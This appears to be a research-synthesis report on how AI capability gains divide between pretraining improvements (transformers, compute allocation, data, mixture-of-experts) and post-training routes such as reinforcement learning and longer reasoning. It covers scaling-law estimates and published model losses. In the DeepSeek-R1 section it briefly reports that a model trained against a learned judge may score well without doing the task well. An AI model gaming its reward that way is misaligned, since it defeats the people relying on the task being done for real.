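The shares are in logarithms because the gains multiply. The first two changes depend on scale and together make up 88% of the total.

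The gain from Hoffmann's recipe grows with compute because Kaplan's recipe leaves larger models increasingly short of data. Under Kaplan's recipe, the number of training tokens (D) grows only as C^0.27, where C is training compute. The penalty for limited data in Hoffmann's formula falls as D^(−0.28), and therefore as C^(−0.076), about half as fast as the reducible loss falls when a developer divides the budget optimally. The formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive gives almost no difference between the two recipes at 10^19 operations, a gain of 1.9× at 10^21 and about 7× at 10^23. Ho's team had estimated a gain of 2 to 4× for the largest models of its time.

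Both figures take Hoffmann's formula as correct and assume that developers had been following Kaplan's advice, though for many models the recipe isn't known. The comparison of Gopher with Chinchilla left open whether better allocation made the curve steeper. If Hoffmann's formula holds, it did at large scale, although the old curve was not a single power law and so had no single exponent to raise.

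The total of 3,360× is much less certain than the pattern behind it. The largest transformer tested had 29 million parameters and trained on 40 tokens per parameter, using about 2 × 10^17 operations, so the extrapolation covers nearly five orders of magnitude of compute. With the measured losses at 10^16 operations held fixed, the total would fall to 485× if the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents were 25% smaller, and rise to 35,860× if it were 25% larger. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho revisits the 2024 estimate and finds the case for scale-dependence persuasive, but describes the LSTM projection as "heroically extrapolating". The essay quotes a total of over 20,000× at 10^23 operations, which comes from an earlier version of Gundlach's paper.

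The LSTM's exponent is the weakest part of the reconstruction. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and published very little on scaling LSTMs, so better tuning might make the LSTM curve steeper. But the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, and Kaplan and colleagues had found that transformers benefit more from long passages, so the test may have understated the transformer's advantage. Earlier work on speech models also found a steeper curve for transformers, so the whole difference is less likely to come from one team's settings.

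*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because their growing budgets led them to look for such algorithms.

### Why the baseline matters

Once some gains depend on scale, there is no single rate of algorithmic progress. Gundlach's team illustrates this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, all built the same way but trained with more compute each year. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, because every increase in compute widens the gap between the two curves. But their efficiency stays constant relative to dense transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, because the team assumes that mixture-of-experts gives the same twofold saving at every scale.

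Both figures describe the same models. The first measures how much more compute it would take to reach today's results with the methods of 2012. Someone forecasting next year's models usually wants to know whether researchers are still improving on current methods, and rapid progress relative to an LSTM doesn't show whether they are.

This also qualifies the common claim that algorithms improve about threefold a year. A laboratory that increases its training compute may see gains of that order from methods it already has, but a university group limited to 10^18 operations will see much less. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses figures from the earlier version of Gundlach's paper to estimate that efficiency doubled about every 7 months for developers who kept scaling up, and about every 13 months at a fixed 10^18 operations. Even the slower rate comes almost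 entirely from the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

### How much came from better data?

Gundlach's team ran no experiments on training data. It judged from earlier studies that better datasets gave a gain of at most about 3×, and left them out of its total. But Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better training text. Epoch AI's essay calls this plausible, partly because a tenfold yearly gain would make DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model released almost six years after GPT-2, about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, and the two designs don't look different enough to explain that.

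An experiment published in September 2026 tested data and model design side by side. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers chose a published model recipe and a public collection of text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model with newer versions of many components, and the text ranged from web pages linked on Reddit to UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection filtered with a trained classifier. The researchers trained combinations of the two at several budgets and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. At a training budget of 10^19 operations, six years of improvements were worth 12.0× for data and 3.7× for model recipes.

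This result seems to contradict Gundlach's mostly because the two studies measured different things. The 2026 experiment began with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it didn't measure the gain from switching from LSTMs. The researchers also looked for the best split between model size and data at every budget, which removes most of the gain from Hoffmann's recipe. The experiment therefore largely excluded the two changes that make up 88% of Gundlach's total.

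The studies broadly agree where they overlap. Gundlach's team found that four post-2017 changes to the transformer gave a combined gain of 1.33×. The 2026 experiment covered more changes over a longer period and found a gain of 3.7×. Both are much smaller than the gains of hundreds or thousands of times that the older estimates imply.

The main disagreement is over data, where the figures are 12.0× and at most 3×. Part of that gap comes from the measure. Loss on a fixed sample of web text mainly measures how well a model predicts web text, while filtered educational material is especially useful for answering exam-like questions. Ho's 22,000× is also based on loss, so a large benchmark gain from data can't simply account for the part that Gundlach's reconstruction leaves unexplained. Part of the gap may also come from the datasets. In a 2024 comparison that Gundlach's team cites, most older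 web datasets were within 3× of one another, but the claimed gain for the comparison's own new dataset was 10×.

Multiplying the 12.0× and 3.7× would also overstate the combined gain, as it did with the separate gains in Gundlach's ablations. The product is 44×, but the researchers' figure for both changes together, 1.57× a year, compounds to only about 15× over six years.

A rougher estimate gives a similar figure for data. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small open training project, can train a model to match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for about $73, compared with about $43,000 for the original. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* guesses that this 600-fold saving could combine 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from software optimisation and 8× from better data. These factors were chosen to fit the total, so they show only that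 a large role for data is consistent with the costs.

Whether better data lowers the curve or changes its slope is less clear. Filtering out useless text helps a small model a great deal because its capacity is limited. A large model can learn from more text, so aggressive filtering may leave it with too little training data. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrank as compute grew, until no filtering worked best. If that holds for the largest models, the 12.0× overstates how much filtering helps them. New or synthetic text could have a different effect, and the 2026 experiment did not test synthetic text.

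The 3.7× for model recipes may understate their value for a different reason. Several changes since 2019 keep large training runs stable, but small runs are stable without them. The experiment measured how efficiently each recipe used 10^19 operations, so it couldn't show whether the 2019 recipe would have worked at all with a million times as many.

### Two small increases in the exponent

Most later changes to the transformer seem to have lowered the curve. Muon, a newer procedure for adjusting parameters, has a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.4× over AdamW across a range of scales when tuned properly. But *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) reports two changes that also made the curve steeper.

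In model growth, training starts with a shallower network, and partway through, the researchers copy its middle layers and train the copies separately. A boundary operator rescales the signal between sections of the network and adds back the output of the first section. The table gives each variant's compute-equivalent gain over a standard transformer.

| Variant | Gain at 10^18 operations | Gain at 10^20 operations | Effect on the curve |
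|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper network | about 1.08× | about 1.08× | Lower |
| Boundary operator | 1.12× | 1.25× | Steeper |
| Model growth with boundary operator | 1.30× | 1.55× | Steeper |

Chen and colleagues then trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model with eight times the compute of the largest run used in the fits. Its loss was slightly below the extrapolated curve, which is better evidence than a fit alone. They project a 2.7× gain at 10^25 operations, though nobody has tested the method near that scale.

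These changes are modest. For each tenfold increase in compute, the gain from model growth rises by about 9% (roughly as C^0.04), while the transformer's advantage over the LSTM about doubles. Gundlach's team found a similar difference between modern and older-style transformers, with exponents of 0.093 and 0.089, and treated it as negligible. The difference is nearly negligible over two orders of magnitude of compute, but over seven, a difference this size almost doubles the saving.

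The choice of training settings can also easily create or hide differences this small. When Chen's team trained the boundary-operator network with settings tuned for a standard transformer, the improvement in the exponent disappeared. Small improvements may therefore be hard to spot early, and comparisons between exponents deserve some suspicion unless the researchers tuned each design separately.

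### Mixture-of-experts

Gundlach's team treated mixture-of-experts as a constant saving of about 2×, which would lower the curve without making it steeper. But Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, and found that the saving over a dense model grew as a power law in compute. The saving also grew as the network used a smaller share of its experts for each token. For a model that activates about 3% of its experts, they predicted a saving of more than 7× at 10^22 operations.

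They tested the prediction with a model that had 17.5 billion parameters but used only 0.85 billion for each token. After training on the same trillion tokens, it slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, using less than a seventh of the compute. This confirms the size of the saving near one compute budget, but the evidence that the saving grows with scale comes from fits to smaller runs. Forethought cites another study that estimates a 20× saving at 10^20 operations, which also grows with scale. The estimates differ widely, but both point to a steeper curve.

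Theory gives some reason for caution. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives the same exponents as for dense networks when it counts only the parameters used for each token, and finds conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants. Adding experts also requires more memory but can add little computation per token, so part of the gain may come from the extra memory, which a compute chart leaves out.

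Mixture-of-experts probably makes the curve steeper over the tested range, but its exponent is poorly known. If it does make the curve steeper, Gundlach's figure of zero progress against dense transformers is too low, because the models in that series would pull further ahead of dense ones as their budgets grew. Changes that help equally at every scale would then account for even less of the total progress.

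### Instruction tuning

GPT-3 often continued a request instead of carrying it out, because OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to carry out requests. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's own attempts. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on the examples, trained a second model to predict the rankings, and then used reinforcement learning to adjust GPT-3 towards answers the second model scored highly.

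The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters. They preferred the full-size InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. Training the full-size version this way took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute (one is 10^15 operations a second for a day), less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) puts the compute-equivalent gain at more than 3,900× for following instructions and more than 130× on some other language benchmarks, with no gain on many others. The 3,900× figure is larger than Gundlach's total for a decade of pretraining research, but the two aren't comparable. Making GPT-3 bigger did little to make it follow instructions, so the old curve was almost flat there,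 and matching even a moderate improvement by scaling would take an enormous amount of compute.

The method also made GPT-3 worse on some reading-comprehension and translation tests, although mixing pretraining text back in recovered much of the loss. Under the fourfold scheme, instruction tuning was mainly a one-off gain. It greatly improved performance on some tasks and changed little on others, and no measured curve showed that ten times the effort would bring the same gain again. It also needed a capable model to work on, and Epoch AI's essay suggests that applying it to a model as small as GPT-2 would probably have been a waste of time.

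## How did reinforcement learning and longer thinking open a second curve?

When OpenAI trained InstructGPT with reinforcement learning (RL), the reward came from a second model that predicted human preferences. To train a reasoning model, developers instead reward it for correctly solving problems whose answers a program can check. This gave developers two more things to scale: the compute used for this kind of training and the compute the finished model uses to think about each problem.

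### Training on answers a program can check

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 but disclosed little about how it trained the model. A much fuller account came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe an experimental model called R1-Zero, which started from the pretrained model DeepSeek-V3 and learned to reason through RL alone. Each training step went as follows:

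1. The model received 32 questions in subjects such as mathematics, programming and logic, and wrote 16 different attempts at each.
2. A program scored every attempt. For mathematics it compared the final answer with the known one, and for programming it ran the code on test cases. The model also earned a reward for setting out its working in the required format.
3. The training procedure compared each attempt with the other attempts at the same question.
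4. It adjusted the model's parameters to make the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less probable, with a limit on how far one step could move the model.

The comparison in the third stage uses a quantity called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward for the question) / standard deviation of those rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. RL therefore needs problems that the model already solves some of the time. A network with random parameters would almost never solve any, which is why developers start from a pretrained model.

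The program scored the final answer and the format but not the reasoning. Longer reasoning raised the chance of a correct answer, so training reinforced it, and R1-Zero's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The model began to check its steps and try alternative approaches, and its use of the word "wait" suddenly rose. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students, its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised accuracy to 86.7%.

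Reinforcement learning and longer thinking interacted during the run. DeepSeek capped each attempt at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps, then doubled the cap for the remaining 2,200 steps. Accuracy and response length both jumped when the cap rose.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. To build the released model, R1, DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning, further training on other kinds of text, and RL that also rewarded helpfulness and safety. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, hardly more than R1-Zero, and it did worse on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%). The extra stages helped far more with following instructions and competitive programming, where the model's rating rose from 1,444 to 2,029.

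R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3, whose pretraining text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, along with web pages of answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues conclude that the pretrained model could already produce plausible solutions, which RL could then identify and strengthen. They also report two limits on the method. No simple program can judge tasks such as writing, and a model trained against a learned judge may find ways to score well without doing the task well. In software engineering, each attempt took so long to test that DeepSeek did little RL, and R1 was only slightly better than DeepSeek-V3 at those tasks.

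### The o1 charts

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) charts o1's accuracy on AIME against the compute used for RL and, separately, against the compute used for thinking during the test. In each chart, compute is on a logarithmic scale and the points lie close to a straight line, so each tenfold increase in compute added about the same number of percentage points.

OpenAI's charts have no numbers on their compute axes. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord worked out from the spacing on the axes that each chart covers about a hundredfold increase in compute. Over that range, more RL raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, and more thinking raised it from about 20% to 80%.

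| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 74.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (expert-level science) | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming rating) | 808 | 1,673 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 88.0% | 90.8% |

The gains were largest on problems that take many steps. But on some writing tasks, people did not prefer o1-preview, an early version of o1, to GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time. Epoch AI points out that o1 achieved its scores without much more training compute than GPT-4o.

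Spending more compute during use was an old idea. Lecture slides from Stanford CS224R (2026), a course on reinforcement learning, give the example of the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which combined a trained network with a search through possible moves during play. A cruder method for language models was to generate many answers and take the most common one. This raised the score of Google's Minerva model on a set of mathematics problems from 33.6% to 50.3%, but the gains levelled off before 100 answers.

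o1 could put extra compute to better use because RL had trained it to do so. *o1 a technical primer* describes the model's working as an implicit search: o1 tries an approach, notices a mistake and starts again, without a separate search program. Sampling many answers still helped on top of that. A vote among 64 answers raised o1's AIME score from 74% to 83%, and choosing the best of 1,000 with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%.

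Repeated attempts can greatly improve a model's results when something can check them, as in programming. OpenAI gave a version of o1 the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. Under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem, far more than human contestants were allowed, it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal.

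### An exchange rate from a board game

If developers can improve performance by using more compute either in training or during use, they need to know how much of one replaces the other. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this trade-off in the board game Hex more than three years before o1. In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped grid, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Jones chose the game partly because its difficulty is easy to adjust by changing the board size.

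He trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, a method in which a network improves by playing against itself, using a search through future moves. Training them all took the equivalent of about 500 hours on a single consumer graphics card. Playing strength rose smoothly with training compute until it neared perfect play, and a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time. The curves from small boards also predicted those on larger ones.

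Jones then varied how much the finished networks searched during play on a 9×9 board. For each tenfold increase in training compute, a network could reach the same strength with about one-fifteenth of the search. A hundredfold increase therefore reduces the search needed by a factor of about 225 (15²). Jones had expected search during play to take much less compute than training. His explanation for the near-equal tradeoff is that search needs to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play across all of them.

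Training and search could replace each other only within limits. Once a network was using the smallest possible search, more training could not reduce the search any further. Each network's strength followed an S-shaped curve as its search grew, so extra search eventually stopped helping. A developer also pays for training once, but for thinking every time someone uses the model.

### Curves that level off

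The straight lines on OpenAI's charts cannot continue forever, because accuracy stops at 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve instead:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after RL with compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling the curve approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

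The middle of such a curve looks nearly straight on a logarithmic scale. With B = 1, for example, the model has made 25% of its eventual gain at a third of C_mid and 75% at three times C_mid. Well past the midpoint, the gap to the ceiling A shrinks roughly as (C_mid/C)^B, which is a power law, as in pretraining, with A in place of the loss floor.

The team spent over 400,000 GPU-hours on RL, mostly training an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, and tested it on 1,000 problems kept out of training. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 predicted the results up to 45,000. These forecasts are useful, but they cover only a twofold and a nearly threefold increase in compute, while OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss covered an increase of at least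 ten-thousandfold.

Khatri and colleagues also compared training recipes to see which choices changed the ceiling and which only changed how soon the model approached it.

| Change to the recipe | Effect on the curve |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Longer answers, from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens | Slower progress at first, higher ceiling |
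| More problems in each training step | Slower progress at first, higher ceiling |
| Larger model | Higher ceiling; passed the smaller model's result with a sixth of the RL compute |
| Less idle time for the chips | Similar ceiling, reached sooner |

A developer who compared only short runs would have rejected longer answers and larger batches, just as a test on small models can miss a steeper pretraining curve. When the team combined its best choices in one recipe and then removed them one at a time, the 8-billion-parameter model's ceiling barely changed, even without the more precise arithmetic. Several choices seem to protect against the same instabilities, so a gain measured in one recipe, including the gain in the first row, may not carry over to another.

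The ceiling in this formula applies to one model, one set of problems and one training recipe, so it is weak evidence about RL in general. The mathematics runs used the same set of about 53,000 problems several times. A developer who adds new kinds of problems or starts from a better pretrained model gets a different curve.

### How pretraining changes the return on RL

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of that starting point. They used chess because models small enough to train many times can play it and a program can check each move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games and taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. They then ran RL on chess puzzles, rewarding the model only if it found every move of the solution.

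Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, the results fitted this law:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the success rate on the puzzles, C_RL is the RL compute, and C_ref is a reference amount of RL compute. The first term, f(L), is the success rate at that reference amount, which is higher when the pretraining loss L is lower. The second term, g(N, T), is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. It grows with the number of pretraining tokens T and, more weakly, with the number of parameters N. More pretraining data therefore gives RL a higher starting point and a larger gain from each tenfold increase in compute. The formula is a straight-line approximation to the middle of an S-curve, and it broke down on easy puzzles once the stronger models had nearly mastered them.

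The best share of compute to devote to RL grew with the budget. With little compute, it was only 5% for the 20-million-parameter model, because a weak player seldom finds a whole solution to learn from. At the largest budgets tested, it was 32%. When Shen's team also used the fitted law to choose the model size, the best share rose from about 20% to 28% as the budget grew.

The direction of this result is more useful than the percentages, because the largest budget in the calculation was 10^21 operations, well below GPT-3's, and all of it went into learning one game. The team also trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematical text and ran RL from 14 points along its pretraining. Longer pretraining again led to higher scores and faster gains from RL, but the team did not work out how best to divide compute for that model.

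RL did much less to raise the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would succeed. For models above 20 million parameters, that chance stayed nearly flat during RL and sometimes fell slightly, whereas more pretraining improved it. This bears on a dispute over whether RL teaches new abilities or makes a model use existing ones more reliably. Shen and colleagues found some of both. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves.

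### Why the early gains were cheap

Developers entering a new regime start by spending only a small share of their total budget on the new resource. A tenfold increase in RL compute then adds little to total spending, yet it moves the model as far along the RL curve as a later tenfold increase that adds far more. If RL uses a fraction s of the pretraining compute, multiplying RL compute by ten multiplies total training compute by (1 + 10s)/(1 + s).

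| RL compute before the increase, relative to pretraining | Growth in total training compute when RL grows tenfold |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 9.2 times |

Early reasoning models were near the top of this table. Epoch AI judged that o1's reasoning training took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million on RL instead of $0.1 million was "enough to get huge gains", and that companies were working to raise that spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars.

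Estimates of how much DeepSeek spent on RL vary. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* puts the cost for R1 at about $1 million, when leading laboratories often spent tens of millions on pretraining a model. That estimate assumes the model generated about 2 trillion tokens, which would make RL about 20% of the pretraining cost. The token count looks too high, at least for R1-Zero, whose 10,400 steps of 512 attempts would come to about 0.2 trillion tokens even if every attempt had reached the length limit. Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's RL at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of pretraining.

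Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, from 2025, used such figures to forecast when the rapid growth in RL compute would end. OpenAI had released o3 four months after o1 and trained it with about ten times as much compute, a figure that almost certainly refers to RL compute. If RL compute kept growing at that pace, it would soon reach the scale of the largest training runs, perhaps within a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning might slow as well.

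The forecast depended little on the exact starting point. Tenfold growth every four months is a thousandfold a year, so RL compute was gaining on total compute by a factor of about 250 a year. It would catch up in about 10 months if it started at 1% of the total and about 15 months if it started at 0.1%, so a tenfold error in the estimate shifts the date by only five months. Other assumptions mattered more. Epoch AI warned that developers might run short of suitable problems, that skills learned from mathematics and code might not carry over to work that is harder to check, and that failed experiments could cost more than the final run.

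The forecast of a rapid catch-up seems to have been right for at least some developers. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI showed a chart without numbers that Ord read as putting its RL compute about level with its pretraining compute. In October 2025 Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had nearly reached that point. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a company blog post, reports that Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, used more compute on RL for its model Composer 1.5 than had gone into pretraining the underlying model. One Cursor model is weak evidence for the post's claim that this is true of frontier laboratories in general.

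The predicted slowdown is harder to check because the largest developers do not publish their RL compute. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a faster trend in capability scores to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models emerged, but those scores also depend on pretraining and better methods, so they can't settle the question either.

### Ord's case that RL buys little

Ord argues that RL scales poorly, and that this was hard to see while RL used little compute. On the o1 charts, accuracy rises about half as steeply with RL compute as with thinking time. A hundredfold increase in thinking took o1 from 20% to 80%, and at the rate on the RL chart, the same gain would take 10,000 times the RL compute. A later OpenAI chart fits this: accuracy on a version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold between early o1 and o3. Ord also found that o1 needed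 about three times as many tokens to match o3, as he expected given that o3 had ten times the RL compute.

Ord then compared RL with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Citing Jones and Epoch AI, he estimates that this improves performance about as much as 1,000 times more thinking. RL compute has to grow by twice as many orders of magnitude as thinking for the same gain, so matching one of those steps through RL alone would take a millionfold increase. An increase that large was possible once because RL started from almost no compute. By his estimate, repeating it from Grok 4's level would take five years of the world's electricity production.

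Ord's millionfold figure is less certain than the slopes behind it. Jones's exchange rate gives 225 times as much thinking, rather than 1,000 times, and squaring 225 gives about 50,000 times as much RL compute. That is still far beyond any developer's budget, but it is 20 times smaller than Ord's figure, and it is based on results from a board game and tests of competition mathematics.

Ord connects the poor scaling to how little a model learns from each RL attempt. Pretraining supplies a correct answer at every token, whereas R1-Zero received its reward only after writing thousands of tokens. Ord estimates that RL gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining. Critics replied that a constant disadvantage shifts the curve sideways on a logarithmic chart without flattening it, and Ord accepted that the explanation didn't quite fit.

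Answers that get longer during training may explain part of the flatter slope. If answer length rises in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute rises with the square of that number. A hundredfold increase in compute then allows only ten times as many steps, which halves the slope. A developer could avoid this by capping answer length, but Khatri's results suggest that a tight cap would also lower the ceiling.

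A more basic objection is that thinking time cannot replace training indefinitely. Each of Jones's networks stopped improving after enough search, and Minerva's gains from voting levelled off within 100 answers. If RL raises the level at which extra thinking stops helping, a model trained with it can solve problems that an older model would fail however long it thought. A single exchange rate between training and thinking time, taken from the straight part of both curves, doesn't account for this limit.

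Ord agrees that RL makes longer thinking useful. In an example from his earlier work, RL let a model make good use of about 30 times as many tokens, and the extra tokens contributed more to the result than the training did directly. He worries about the cost, because users have to pay for the longer thinking every time they use the model. His critics expect people to pay more for a model that can complete longer and more valuable tasks. Ord doubts that most consumers would pay more than about ten times today's price per question.

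A laboratory can turn some of that recurring cost into a one-off cost by paying for long reasoning once and using the results to train a model that needs less of it. DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's written reasoning, and they outperformed their original versions. Epoch AI notes that the non-reasoning version of xAI's Grok 3 did well on AIME 2025, which suggests that xAI had trained it on the output of reasoning models.

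Ord's projection also assumes that the recipe and the pretrained model stay the same. He wrote when pretraining seemed to have stalled, but the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has fallen faster since early 2026. If Shen's chess result holds for large language models, RL on those newer models should start from a higher level and gain more from each tenfold increase in compute than it did on o1. Nobody outside the laboratories has the training curves needed to check this. Ord's point about the budget holds regardless of how much each increase gains. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies the whole training bill by 5.5.

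## How much of the progress since 2024 came from each route?

OpenAI and Anthropic kept their pretraining losses secret until late 2026, when they published them within two weeks of each other. Before then, outsiders could only guess how good the pretrained models behind the companies' products were. At OpenAI, almost all the measured progress between GPT-4 and the end of 2025 came from methods applied after pretraining, mainly RL and longer thinking. In 2026 pretraining began to improve quickly again, and researchers disagree about why.

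### Models with the same pretraining loss

Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models, going back to GPT-3.5. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author on the 2020 scaling-law paper, responded with Anthropic's losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He compared them with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figures below come from 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on both companies' charts. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives the same figures apart from rounding.

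| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Each company measures loss on its own code, so OpenAI's losses can't be compared with Anthropic's. The AECI scores use one scale for both companies. For o3, that scale is close to Epoch AI's public index, on which o3 scores 147.

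GPT-4o, o1 and o3 come closest to a controlled experiment. Their losses are so similar that OpenAI probably built all three on the same pretrained model or close relatives of it, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. On the public index, GPT-5 scores 20 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 14 months earlier. Better pretraining over the same period produced GPT-4.5, whose loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and whose score was 10 points higher. OpenAI therefore gained about twice as much from its work after pretraining as from pretraining its largest model at the time.

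The three Claude models show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with a gain of 10.5 points at constant loss. Only the last, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could reason at length before answering, so the 3-point gain from 3.5 to 3.6 must have come from other changes after pretraining.

OpenAI's loss then stayed almost flat through 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, a model almost three years older. It concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and other work after pretraining. On Epoch AI's public index, OpenAI's best score rose from 147 for o3 in April 2025 to 155 for GPT-5.2 Pro that December, and little of that gain came from a lower loss.

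We still can't calculate from these comparisons what percentage of the progress came from each route. OpenAI released GPT-4o's pretrained model with and without heavy RL, but it never released a version of GPT-4.5 with RL on the scale of o3's. If the two gains added up, such a model would have scored 159 (127 + 10 + 22). Shen's chess experiments suggest that it might have scored higher, because better pretraining increased the gains from RL. In that case, part of the gain would have come from the two routes together.

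### What equal losses can hide

Pretraining methods can improve even while loss stays flat. A developer who finds a method twice as efficient can train a better model for the same money or an equally good one for half. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, and RL is also cheaper on a smaller model. Some of the gain from longer thinking may therefore depend on pretraining research that OpenAI used to cut costs, and that contribution would not appear in a chart of loss against date.

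The losses also cover only code, so two pretrained models could predict OpenAI's codebase equally well but differ on science or law. AECI has a different bias, because Anthropic chose its benchmarks. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. A capability that few of those benchmarks measure would hardly affect the score.

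Changes in how models split text into tokens could distort the longer trend. OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer needed 5% fewer tokens for the same code, each token would carry more information, so a loss of 0.904 would correspond to about 0.86 on the old scale. The real improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o would then be several times larger than the chart shows. The comparison of GPT-4o with o1 and o3 would still hold, as long as all three split text the same way.

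Another reason to give small differences in loss little weight is that, according to Kaplan, several choices can raise the measured loss without weakening the final model. These include how the learning rate shrinks near the end of training and whether the model also trains on a second objective. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) raises similar doubts in assessing a proposed cap on loss. Such choices could easily explain the 0.002 difference between o1 and o3, though probably not the gap between o3 and GPT-4.5.

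### When did capabilities speed up?

If the second route added a new source of progress in 2024, overall capability scores should have started to rise faster around then. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this with four measures: ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2. In WeirdML V2, models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

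For each measure, the researchers tried eight curves, from a single straight line, which grew slowest, to a hyperbola, which grew fastest and reaches infinity at a finite date. A more flexible curve will always fit past data at least as well, so they judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. They fitted each curve to the early data, checked its errors over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. The broad conclusions were the same across four ways of preparing the data, which included counting only record-setting models or only the main releases from three companies.

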